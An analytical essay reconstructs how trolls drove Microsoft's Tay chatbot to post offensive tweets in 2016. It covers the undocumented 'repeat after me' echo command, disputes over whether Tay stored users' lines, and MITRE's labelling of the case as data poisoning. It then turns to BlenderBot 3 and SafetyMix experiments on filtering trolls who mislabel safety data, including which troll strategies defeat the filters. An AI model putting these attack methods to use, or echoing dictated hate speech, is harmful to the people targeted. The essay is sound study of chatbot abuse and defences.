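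Microsoft had been running the chatbot XiaoIce in China since 2014. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce and that its success had made the company wonder whether such a chatbot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". That figure may overstate the number of users, since *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo and chatted with 15 million of them.

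XiaoIce had apparently caused no comparable trouble, and several writers attributed this to Chinese censorship. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, whose intuition was that censors and users' fear of losing their accounts might have protected the chatbot from abuse. If he was right, Microsoft could learn little from XiaoIce's record about what would happen on Twitter. But BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that Microsoft had also released a similar chatbot in Japan without such trouble, which Chinese censorship can't explain.

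Lee wrote that his team had added "a lot of filtering", carried out extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience. Testers with that aim may behave quite differently from people trying to make a chatbot praise Hitler. Lee also said the company had prepared for many types of abuse, but he didn't list them.

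Outside accounts of Tay's filters conflict. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes guardrails on certain topics, such as Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014. Yet Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* points out that Tay could post even the best-known racial slur against Black people. So Microsoft had blocked some subjects in advance but either left out the slur or applied the block to only some of Tay's output.

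### 23 March by the hour

Several sources give clock times for that Wednesday, but most don't name a time zone. The *Tay AI* entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of internet culture, puts Tay's first tweet at 8:14 a.m. and the shutdown at about midnight, without a zone for either. It puts the first post about Tay on 4chan, an anonymous message board, at around 2 p.m. Eastern. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) says the first 4chan thread began at 11:00, also without a zone. The blog's author stamped his own updates with Pacific time, which is three hours behind Eastern. If the blog's other times are also Pacific, the two accounts agree.

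The end of the run is easier to establish. A tweet's identification number encodes the time of posting. TheWrap's *Microsoft’s ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Twitter Bot Tay Turns Nazi, Is Shut Down* links to a tweet from Tay, apparently its farewell, whose number corresponds to 12:20 a.m. Eastern on 24 March. Fast Co.Design reports that the run lasted 16 hours, which would put its start at 8:20 a.m. Eastern. Know Your Meme's 8:14 is therefore probably Eastern too, although TheWrap reports that Microsoft pulled Tay after 15 hours.

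On that reading, the day went as follows.

| Event | Probable Eastern time | Hours since first tweet |
|---|---|---|
| First tweet | 8:14 a.m. | 0 |
| First 4chan thread | about 2 p.m. | 5.8 |
| A Twitter user finds "repeat after me" | about 7:50 p.m. | 11.6 |
| Someone posts instructions on 4chan | 7:55 p.m. | 11.7 |
| Farewell tweet | 12:20 a.m., 24 March | 16.1 |

The thread appeared on /pol/, 4chan's politics board, where users like to provoke people they see as mainstream or politically correct. It drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with Tay. According to the blog Exploring Possibility Space, the users were trolling Tay more or less at random at this stage and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. They got a lot of laughs, but Exploring Possibility Space argues that Tay was "not poisoned in the first few hours". Vanian's launch report, which Fortune published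 at 2:46 p.m. Eastern, fits this account because it still describes a sarcastic chatbot that joked about marijuana, although he may have finished writing before the 4chan thread got going.

Nearly six hours after the thread began, a Twitter user stumbled on the command "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever the user dictated. Microsoft had apparently not documented the command. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that it worked.

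BuzzFeed News reported that one user tried to provoke Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues. When the user then asked it to repeat the remark, it did. Whatever kept Tay off the subject in its own answers did not stop it from repeating a user's words. Users also misused the photo feature, which circled a face in a picture and added a caption, by sending it pictures of Hitler.

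By the end of the day Tay had denied the Holocaust, called for genocide, praised Hitler and insulted women. It produced some of this output without being asked to repeat anything. When the reporter for MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) teased Tay about failing to choose between two pop singers, it replied with a remark about rape.

If the times in the table are right, Tay had been online for almost 12 hours before the instructions appeared on 4chan, and Microsoft switched it off about four and a half hours later. Most of the 16 hours usually cited therefore passed before the best-documented method of attack was widely known.

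### What Microsoft's staff did during the run

MIT Technology Review put Tay's total at more than 96,000 tweets, an average of about 100 a minute over 16 hours, not counting its conversations on Kik and GroupMe. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the AI specialist Azeem Azhar as saying that Microsoft could have moderated Tay by hand for the first few days, though this would have slowed its replies. That looks feasible, since a moderator who needs five seconds per tweet can check 12 a minute. Eight or nine people working at once could have kept up with the average rate, though busy periods would have needed more.

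Staff spent hours deleting tweets after Tay had posted them, according to the Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). They were still deleting tweets after Tay's farewell. One about the comedian Ricky Gervais and Hitler disappeared on Thursday morning while the Post was writing about it. By then many screenshots were circulating. The deletions also would not have removed anything harmful that Tay had stored.

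Staff may have changed the program as well. Some users had spent the day trying to get Tay to support Gamergate, an online campaign notorious for harassing women in the video game industry. The Post presents one reply, "i think i do", as part of that effort. Tay then began sending nearly identical answers to questions about Gamergate, such as "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly."

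The Post took this as a sign that Tay's team, which had its own editorial staff, had stepped in. Exploring Possibility Space likewise attributed the answer to a fixed rule that bypassed the chatbot's language system. Harvard's account says that Tay had no guardrail on Gamergate at first, which supports the idea that somebody added one during the run. Both replies in the Post are dated 23 March but show no time, so the order of events depends on the newspaper's account. Microsoft didn't confirm the change.

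A rule like this is quick to write and works immediately, but it covers only the topic its author had in mind. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of Gamergate, posted a screenshot that night of Tay calling her a whore after another user prompted it. She wrote that it had taken people only hours to ruin the bot for her. Meanwhile, Know Your Meme reports, fans of the original Tay accused Microsoft of censoring it.

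Tay's last message that night was "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". Cheng woke up to find that her chatbot had been posting offensive tweets.

### Peter Lee's apology

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. Ingram quotes a Thursday morning statement in which the company called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." This made the responses sound like a side effect of learning. In another statement, included in NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet*, Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and didn't mention learning.

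Lee's post of Friday 25 March is the fullest account Microsoft gave that week. He was "deeply sorry" for the offensive tweets, which he said did not represent the company or how it had designed Tay. He explained briefly that in the first 24 hours "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he wrote, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". As a result, Tay had posted reprehensible words and images, and the company took full responsibility for not foreseeing this.

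Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. He didn't mention "repeat after me" or 4chan, or say whether Tay had stored anything from the attackers. The Post and Vanian both noted that he hadn't explained the oversight, and Microsoft declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm. Some of this secrecy may have been justified, since Lee said that engineers were still working on "the specific vulnerability", and companies don't usually publish the details of a flaw before fixing it.

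He described one attack and one vulnerability, which fits a faulty command somewhat better than a general tendency to absorb whatever people say. But later in the post he wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which suggests the general tendency instead. He may have meant AI systems in general, since the sentence comes from a passage about future research.

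Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. He also defended testing in public, arguing that the company could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that good AI required repeated trials with many people, often in public. He wanted Microsoft to proceed cautiously, one step at a time, and without offending people. He didn't say how the company would check a new version before its next public trial.

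### The accidental return

Tay returned five days later. HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return* puts its return at around 3 a.m. Eastern on Wednesday 30 March (midnight at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle). Tay soon posted that it was smoking kush, a kind of cannabis, in front of the police. The Independent's *TayTweets* also mentions a few foul-mouthed tweets.

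Tay mostly repeated one sentence, "You are too fast, please take a rest". Business Insider guessed that this was an automatic reply to anyone who sent Tay too many messages. Tay had somehow sent it to itself, and each copy triggered another. Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016) also describes Tay replying to its own tweets. Because each message mentioned Tay's own account, it appeared in the feeds of Tay's followers. Fortune (2016) put their number at more than 200,000, about four times the figure MIT Technology Review had given the day after launch.

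Know Your Meme counted 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. Microsoft then stopped Tay and made the account private. The company said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay on Twitter during testing, though some people suspected a hack. Tay never returned to the public, and Microsoft released a more guarded successor, Zo, that December.

Tay's return shows that Microsoft was testing the bot within a week of the shutdown, and that the test system could still post to the live account. A mistake during testing was enough to bypass whatever approval Lee had in mind for Tay's comeback.

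It is much harder to tell what, if anything, the attackers had left behind in the program. Fortune noted that Tay was not posting racist or misogynistic messages this time. But most of the 4,200 tweets were the repeated sentence, which was almost certainly a fixed text, so very few of them are evidence of Tay's stored knowledge. It was also the middle of the night in America, and trolls had only 15 minutes to notice that Tay was back.

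Microsoft didn't say which version it had been testing. The engineers might have restored a copy from before 23 March, or added stricter filters to the version they had shut down. They might also have only removed the "repeat after me" command, which would have been enough if Tay had never stored the attackers' sentences. Any of these versions could probably have run for a quarter of an hour without posting racist tweets.

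The drug tweet doesn't settle whether trolls taught Tay what to say either. Vanian had already seen Tay joking about marijuana on the afternoon of its launch. The joke may well have come from the comedians or the public data, in which case Tay could have posted it without any influence from trolls.

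## Whether Tay learned what it said

Tay's offensive tweets could have arisen in four ways. Tay may have repeated users' words on command without storing them. It may have saved users' messages and reused them as replies to other people, as Cleverbot does. Its statistical model may have changed with every message, so that a day of abuse made abusive sentences more likely. Or the offensive material may already have been in the public data Microsoft used to build Tay, in which case Tay could have posted it to the first person who asked the right question.

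Storing lines and updating a model are both forms of online learning, and they are the only explanations in which one user corrupted the replies another received. More than one explanation may be true, since Tay seems to have combined hand-written rules with some other way of composing replies, but each predicts something different about the tweets.

| Explanation | What the tweets should look like |
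|---|---|
| Echoing on command | Offensive tweets match what the same user has just dictated, and nobody else receives them |
| Stored user lines | A stranger receives, word for word, a line that somebody else typed earlier that day |
| A model that changed during the day | Replies to neutral questions get worse hour by hour, and some are sentences nobody typed |
| Bad training data | Some questions get offensive replies from the first hour, and the rate stays about the same |

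### The evidence for echoing

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, argued within days of the shutdown that nearly all of Tay's offensive posts were echoes of what users had sent it. In *Repeat After Me* (2016), he describes a typical exchange of four messages. The user wrote "repeat after me", Tay agreed to try, the user sent something offensive, and Tay posted it back. The user then took a screenshot of only the last message, which made the words look like Tay's own. Ottenheimer compares this to recording your own voice and blaming the tape recorder.

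His evidence is his own reading of Tay's tweets, which he describes vaguely. He writes, "Of the tens of thousands I analyzed it was almost always dictation", without saying whether he means tens of thousands of tweets or tens of thousands of offensive ones. It is hard to believe that he read tens of thousands of offensive tweets. At its average rate of 100 tweets a minute, Tay would have sent about 26,000 between the posting of the instructions on 4chan and the shutdown. At most half of those could have been dictated text, because in the four-message exchange he describes, Tay also sent a reply agreeing to repeat. He probably read tens of thousands of tweets of all kinds and found that users had dictated most of the offensive ones. He doesn't say how many were offensive or describe the exceptions, and he calls the examples he posted a "small non-random sample".

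Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, wrote the blog Exploring Possibility Space, which gave several of the clock times for Tay's run. He first wrote that the command had done lasting damage. He thought dictated text had entered Tay's language system and become "reusable and remixable", and that further abuse had reinforced it. He withdrew this in an update stamped 5:25 p.m., after searching for cases where Tay used dictated text later and finding none. He now believed that Tay repeated the text only straight after the command.

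I would count this retraction as better evidence than Ottenheimer's total.

Thomas looked for evidence that would distinguish learning from echoing, and the result went against his own theory. But he didn't say how many tweets he searched, and Microsoft had already deleted many of the worst ones. He also had no access to Tay's code or test results, and he described his claims as extrapolations from the evidence and his experience in software development.

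### Where the command came from

Thomas blamed poor software testing. He thought "repeat after me" was a rule that developers had written for their own use and forgotten to remove. A reader then commented that chatbots of the late 1990s had the same feature. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that Microsoft had built Tay's rules on ALICE, a free chatbot program, or on something similar. ALICE uses a language called AIML, in which each rule pairs a phrase to look for with a reply.

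He found a copy of an ALICE rule file from 2001 with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and he tried both phrases on a live version of ALICE. When he typed "repeat this" followed by some words, ALICE repeated the words. When he typed "repeat after me", it answered with three dots. The 2001 rule for "repeat after me" didn't repeat the user's words either, and its reply was an instruction to have a conversation and stop playing word games.

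So neither version of ALICE echoed text in response to the phrase that worked on Tay. The command that did work on ALICE took its text from the same message, whereas in Ottenheimer's account Tay took it from the next one. Microsoft could have changed ALICE's rule, but its engineers could just as easily have written such a simple feature themselves. Ottenheimer nevertheless cites Thomas's work as "scientific proof" and says that Thomas reverse-engineered the bot, although Thomas tested ALICE, not Tay.

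Even if Thomas is right about ALICE, this explains only the command. It says nothing about how Tay composed the rest of its replies.

### Replies that nobody dictated

Ottenheimer also claims that The Verge reached the same conclusion, which is only partly true. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that a search of Tay's tweets showed users had dictated many of the nastiest ones. But the article also gives examples of tweets that nobody had asked Tay to repeat, and suggests that some of the abuse was "sinking in".

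The Guardian reported the best-known example. During an unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and agreed that no command came before the reply.

But he didn't think it required any learning from trolls. It looked to him as if Tay had generated the sentence from a large body of text, linking Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then attaching them to Gervais. He suggested that asking whether Gervais was a Christian might have produced a similarly structured sentence about Jesus. His explanation is plausible, because people had argued online about Hitler's religious views for years before Tay, and ordinary public data would contain many of those arguments. The sentence might even be somebody's old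 joke that Tay copied word for word.

Tay may still have learned some of what it said. Trolls mentioned Hitler to Tay many times that day, and if the model changed with every message, it could have become more likely to bring him up. Showing this would require evidence that Tay mentioned Hitler less often in the morning than later in the day when asked similar questions.

Tay's denial of the Holocaust is even weaker evidence of learning. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. The same words would be a harmless reply to a question about a rumour or the plot of a film. A program that picks a common answer to "Did it happen?" could produce them without having received any message about the Holocaust. Tay's replies to the same question about other events, such as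 the moon landing, would help show whether it was answering this way.

The Verge's other examples contradict each other. Users who tweeted Caitlyn Jenner's former name at Tay could get a reply calling her a hero or one denying that she was a woman. Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also said that it loved feminism. The hostile reply about Jenner mentioned her 2015 woman of the year award, so people had probably tweeted much the same thing before Tay existed.

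A chatbot drawing on a large collection of sentences by different people would give contradictory answers like these from the start, whether people wrote the sentences before the launch or during it. If trolls had been steadily changing a shared model, its replies should have become more hostile during the day. The Verge gives no times for its examples, so they can't show whether this happened.

Tay sent over 96,000 tweets, and people shared the shocking ones. If only one in a thousand had been shocking by accident, there would have been about 96 of them, far more than any of these articles quotes. Many users were also asking questions designed to produce a shocking answer. One would therefore expect a few awful replies even if Tay had learned nothing that day.

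### Claims that Tay learned

Several writers stated as fact that Tay had learned from its abusers, but they mostly reasoned from how such a system ought to work. The Guardian's first report, as quoted by Exploring Possibility Space, acknowledged that Tay was in most cases only repeating other users' statements, but added that "the nature of AI means that it learns from those interactions".

Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, concluded that Tay had drawn on racist remarks when answering other people. Walker relied on a Tay developer's statement to BuzzFeed that the more you talked to Tay, the better it could speak to you in an appropriate and relevant way. The statement doesn't support that conclusion, because it describes Tay adapting to the person it is talking to, which Tay could do with the kind of personal profile it kept.

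In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote that Tay worked by "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words" from users, and that this hardly deserved to be called learning. In the terms used here, it would be online learning, much like MegaHAL's. Hammond may well have been right, but he doesn't say how he knew. He ends by wishing that Tay would explain the source of each of its tweets, which suggests that he didn't have this information either.

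An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who said they had worked on Tay in its early stages at Microsoft, wrote that Tay was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. Nobody can check this, and the commenter said they had left the company before the scandal because they disagreed with the project's direction.

Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't settle whether Tay learned what it said. A search engine could search a fixed collection of old tweets or one that grew as users typed, and the commenter doesn't say which Tay did. They compare Tay's behaviour to a "googlebomb", in which people plant material to manipulate a search engine's results. That comparison would fit if Tay stored what users typed, but the commenter may have meant it only loosely.

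### What would settle the question

Microsoft has not published Tay's code or logs, and it deleted many of the tweets. A spokesperson declined to confirm to Quartz that any particular tweet was genuine (*Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*). Most of the surviving evidence is therefore screenshots, which people chose because they were shocking and which could have been cropped or faked.

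A screenshot of a single tweet proves little about whether Tay learned what it said. Nextgov's *Microsoft's Chatbot Became a Racist Jerk After Less Than a Day* (2016), citing The Telegraph, quotes a deleted tweet in which Tay said, "Repeat after me, Hitler did nothing wrong." A user may have typed the whole sentence, including "Repeat after me," and had Tay copy it. Or Tay may have stored the sentence from one user and sent it to another, which would be learning. The tweet would look the same in both cases without the messages that came before it.

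The most direct proof that Tay learned from users would be an unusual phrase that one user dictated and Tay later sent to someone who had never typed it. The phrase would have to be absent from Microsoft's training data, and the second user's whole conversation would have to be available to check that they hadn't supplied the words themselves. A handful of such cases would show that Tay stored users' lines.

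If Tay's model changed during the day, it could have produced new sentences, so searching for matching phrases might not reveal the change. Microsoft could test for a change if it kept copies of Tay from the morning and night of the launch. Engineers would ask both copies the same few thousand neutral questions and count the offensive answers. If the morning copy also produced the claim that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, Tay could not have learned it from the trolls.

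### How Tay became a case of data poisoning

*ATLAS* (2020), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats it as settled that Tay learned what it said. Its entry on Tay, case AML.CS0009 ("Tay Poisoning"), says that Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data and that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew this data with racist language. The entry claims that, as a result, Tay repeated the language unprompted to "innocent users".

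This is nearly the same account that Thomas published and then withdrew, in which text that users dictated to Tay became part of what it could say to others. MITRE gives no example of a dictated phrase reaching an innocent user.

MITRE's entry cites Peter Lee's apology, two databases of AI incidents and an article from 2019. Lee didn't say that Tay had stored anything. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language, but its only example of an unprompted reply is the one about Gervais. The AI Incident Database, one of the two databases cited, collects published reports about Tay, including the Verge and IEEE Spectrum articles. Much of the support for the entry therefore comes from the same few press reports.

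MITRE may have had better information than it cites, since somebody at Microsoft who had seen the logs could have supplied the account. The entry names Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, and according to Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia, MITRE and Microsoft released the catalogue's first version together in 2020. But an early version of the entry, in *Case Studies Page*, names no reporter and cites only Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article. That version already says that attackers poisoned Tay's training data, and it doesn't mention "repeat after me".

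MITRE's own definition of data poisoning excludes echoing. According to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, attackers poison a dataset by changing the data or the labels that a model uses. A user who makes a chatbot repeat a sentence changes neither. The abuse might have poisoned a later version if Microsoft had trained one on the day's logs, but that couldn't explain tweets from the same day. Other writers have since called Tay a case of data poisoning without this qualification. ISACA's *Subverting AI's Intellect*, for instance, lists Tay among its "real-world examples".

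### Tay as a design failure

Other commentators focused more on who was to blame than on the mechanism. Sinders (2016), who designed and tested chatbot software for a living, argued in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* that a bot which people can teach to be racist has a design flaw, and that its makers are responsible. She criticised Microsoft for not preparing answers on topics such as rape and domestic violence, even though Twitter had a long history of harassment.

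Sinders assumed that users had trained Tay, and that more racist questions made it more racist. Her main argument doesn't depend on that assumption, because a command that lets any stranger publish any sentence under a company's name is also a design flaw, and arguably a more obvious one.

The right fix depends on how Tay came to produce its offensive tweets. Hammond lists four fixes that people had already suggested: a list of forbidden terms, a limit on learning from any single user, a ban on using newly learned material in public, and human moderation. If Tay only echoed users and drew on bad training data, the limit on learning and the ban on new material would have done nothing. Removing the "repeat after me" command would have stopped the echoing but would not have prevented the reply about Ricky Gervais.

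New America also describes Tay's failures as a series of design flaws, and criticises Microsoft for saying only that Tay was trained on "public data". It suggests that companies let the public or an outside organisation examine such data, but warns that this could expose the people who wrote it. An outside examiner could have searched Tay's training data for the sentences about Gervais and Jenner.

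The same article cites *Talking to Bots*, a 2016 paper by Gina Neff and Peter Nagy that describes two common reactions to the scandal. Some people saw Tay as a mirror of society, and others saw it as a sign of a future in which users are helpless against powerful technology. New America considers the mirror comparison partly right but points out that Microsoft's choices shaped what Tay reflected.

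### What Tay can say about speed

Because the mechanism is uncertain, Tay is a poor measure of how fast users can corrupt a learning system. The usual figure of 16 hours is how long Tay ran before it was shut down. If Tay only echoed its users, there was no corruption to time, because nobody received bad output that Tay had picked up from someone else. In that case, each attack took as long as typing two messages and would have worked equally well in the first minute or after a year. If the bad material came from the training data, the problem was there before any user arrived.

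Tay's time to corruption can be measured only if Tay stored users' lines or updated a shared model, and even then 16 hours is just an upper limit. The first 4chan thread appeared about ten hours before the shutdown, so abuse from 4chan had at most that long to take effect. If the attackers got their material in through "repeat after me", as MITRE says, they had about four and a half hours between discovering it and the shutdown. The actual time could be anything below these limits, even a few minutes. MegaHAL is better evidence that corruption can be very fast, because its design is published.

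## BlenderBot 3: learning from the public with trolls filtered out

Microsoft said it had prepared Tay for abuse but never explained how. Meta planned to train its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on the public's conversations with it, and Meta's researchers published both the design and their methods for keeping trolls out of the training data. BlenderBot 3 went online on 5 August 2022, six years after Tay and a few months before ChatGPT, as a research demonstration for adults in the United States. It ran on a language model with 175 billion weights and could search the internet before it answered.

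### How Meta planned to learn from users

Meta AI (2022) described a cycle of collecting feedback on the chatbot's replies, using it to improve the model, putting the new version online and starting again. This is batch retraining with a gated update, and the model was frozen between versions.

Users had to be over 18 and, before chatting, accept that the chatbot might make untrue or offensive statements and agree not to provoke offensive ones on purpose. They could tick a box to keep a conversation out of the data that Meta shared with other researchers.

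A safety classifier (a separate program that sorts text into safe and unsafe) checked each reply. If it labeled a reply unsafe, the chatbot gave a stock answer instead. Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside any reply, and after a thumbs-down they could give a reason, such as rude, nonsensical or off-topic.

Meta's researchers then removed personal details, paid crowdworkers to rate a sample of the messages, filtered the data and trained a new version offline. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) published the result ten months after the launch in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Even if a troll's message from the first weekend had passed every filter, it would have taken months to affect another user through retraining.

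### The first weekend

The chatbot gave offensive answers almost immediately. Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal posted screenshots in which the chatbot claimed that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich" (Hearing, 2022, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*). It told CNN's reporter that it was human, watched anime and had an Asian wife (Thorbecke, 2022, *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*).

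Three days after the launch, Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, wrote that the company had collected 70,000 conversations, "which we will use to improve BlenderBot 3", so Meta had not yet trained on them. Some reports suggested instead that the chatbot was learning as it talked. Hearing wrote that it "learns from conversations it has", and Bloomberg News' *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) compared it with Tay.

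The replies also suggest that the chatbot drew on older material. Gruber (2022) quotes an exchange in which an Insider reporter opened a new chat and asked who the current president was. The chatbot named Trump and said he had been elected in 2016. No earlier message in that chat could have prompted this, but text written during Trump's first term would explain it. On launch day, users also shared the chatbot's unflattering opinions of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Information Age (2022) notes that the chatbot drew some of its replies from internet searches. This may be why it called Zuckerberg both "a good businessman" and "too creepy and manipulative", two of the answers Meyer (2022) collected in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*.

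A hostile user's messages could still make the chatbot's replies worse in the same conversation, but they didn't affect other users' conversations. Crowdworkers later judged 2.4% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in conversations with hostile users and 0.6% in the others.

Meta left the chatbot online. Pineau called the offensive replies "painful" but argued that researchers needed public demonstrations to build robust systems. She also reported that users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. The true share was probably much higher, because flagging was optional. In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, users flagged about 0.1% of replies, but crowdworkers who rated every message in a sample judged 1.1% inappropriate.

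### How many of the users were trolls

The crowdworkers also rated the humans' messages, which did worse than the chatbot's. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages poor. They judged 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of all human messages, rude or inappropriate. In the later, larger sample, the share of all human messages judged rude or inappropriate was 10%.

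Most of the inappropriate messages came from a minority of participants. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which put about 30% of participants in this group. Crowdworkers found 23% of the human messages in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in the rest. The 5% cut-off is fairly arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, but the difference between the groups is large.

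Meta had not seen this behaviour before the launch. The users it recruited earlier through advertisements were much less hostile and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. The trolls came after the news reports and social media posts. Microsoft's studies of Tay before its launch may have been misleading for the same reason.

### The SafetyMix experiment

Ju and colleagues measured how much damage trolls can do to a program that learns from users' judgements, and how much of that damage a filter can prevent. In their test, SafetyMix, they trained a safety classifier on messages that users had labelled safe or unsafe. Trolls who corrupted such a classifier would harm a chatbot only indirectly, whereas other researchers have poisoned chatbots' replies directly.

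Crowdworkers had written the messages for an earlier project, and the researchers simulated the users. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user, which makes roughly twenty users. In the main tests half of them were "helpers", who labelled every message correctly, and the other half were trolls of a single type:

- Standard trolls gave ordinary messages the wrong label 80% of the time.
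- Master trolls did the same with messages that are hard to judge, such as an insult containing no rude words.
- Lazy trolls picked the label at random 80% of the time.
- Safe trolls marked everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls marked everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls supplied only unsafe messages that are hard to judge, and marked them all safe.

The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, of which 100 were unsafe. They used a balanced score, which gives the safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so a classifier that marked everything as safe would have an error rate of 50% rather than 10%.

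All the filters start by splitting the training data into parts and predicting the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. A message-level filter removes each message whose predicted label differs from the user's. A user-level filter counts how often each user disagrees with the predictions and drops all the messages of anyone who disagrees too often. A combined filter drops the worst users first and then removes individual messages from the rest.

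The table gives the error rates, with a perfect filter that removes exactly the wrong labels for comparison.

| Type of troll | No filter | Messages only | Users only | Users and messages | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
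| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Standard trolls mislabelled 80% of half the messages, or 40% of the training set, and raised the error rate from 4% to 31%. The combined filter reduced the error rate to 12%.

Ju and colleagues conclude that a filter should take each user's whole record into account, but the table supports this only if the filter also checks individual messages. Removing whole users worked less well against standard trolls than checking messages one at a time, because these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly, and losing good data matters in a training set of only 200.

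The researchers also tried a softer method that never bans anyone outright. It gives each message $x$ a trust score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gives the user's label, and $g(x)$ is the average of that probability over the same user's other messages. With $\alpha = 0.5$, if a label has a probability of 0.6 and the user's other labels average 0.2, the message scores 0.4. The filter removes messages that score below a threshold. This method cut the error from standard trolls to 15%.

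### What a filter leaves behind

The effect of any filter on the hostile share of the data depends on three numbers. Let $h$ be the share of messages that are hostile, $r$ the share of hostile messages that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of good messages that it removes by mistake. The hostile share of what remains is

$$\frac{h(1-r)}{h(1-r)+(1-h)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are hostile, and the filter catches 80% of them but also removes 5% of the good ones. That leaves 20 hostile messages and 855 good ones, so the hostile share falls from 10% to 20/875, or about 2.3%.

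Catching more hostile messages would help more than removing fewer good ones by mistake. Raising the catch rate to 90% would lower the hostile share of the messages that pass the filter to 1.2%, while ending false removals would lower it only to 2.2%. If trolls sent half of all messages, 17% of those that passed the original filter would be hostile.

In SafetyMix the filters made far more mistakes than this. Against standard trolls, the combined filter caught 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were wrong. It must therefore have discarded nearly half of the correct labels to reduce the wrong ones from 40% of the data to about 18%. Meta, with millions of messages, could tolerate such losses, but a small project might not be able to.

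If a filter removes a larger share of the good messages than of the hostile ones, it makes the data worse.

### Why gaslight trolls defeat the filters

With gaslight trolls, the combined filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. The filter's main weakness is that its predictions come from a model trained on the same users' labels. In this setting, only the trolls supply hard messages, all of which are unsafe but labelled safe. The model therefore sees no correctly labelled hard messages and tends to predict the trolls' labels.

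The message-level filter is the clearest example of a filter making the data worse. It caught only 12% of the trolls' labels, and 71% of the labels it removed were accurate. By the formula, this raised the share of wrong labels from 50% to about 55%.

The combined filter's failure is harder to explain. It caught 63% of the trolls' labels, which should have reduced the share of wrong labels to about 34%, but the classifier got worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between safe and unsafe labels may be part of the problem. If the helpers' messages were typical of the collection, only about ten of the 200 carried a correct "unsafe" label. Removing a few of those by mistake would do much more harm than removing a few safe messages, but the formula counts all messages equally.

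That can't be the whole explanation, because the user-level filter removed only wrong labels in this setting and still raised the error to 38%. The small validation set may also be a cause. The researchers decided when to stop training using 24 further messages from the same mix of users, and perhaps one of them was correctly marked unsafe.

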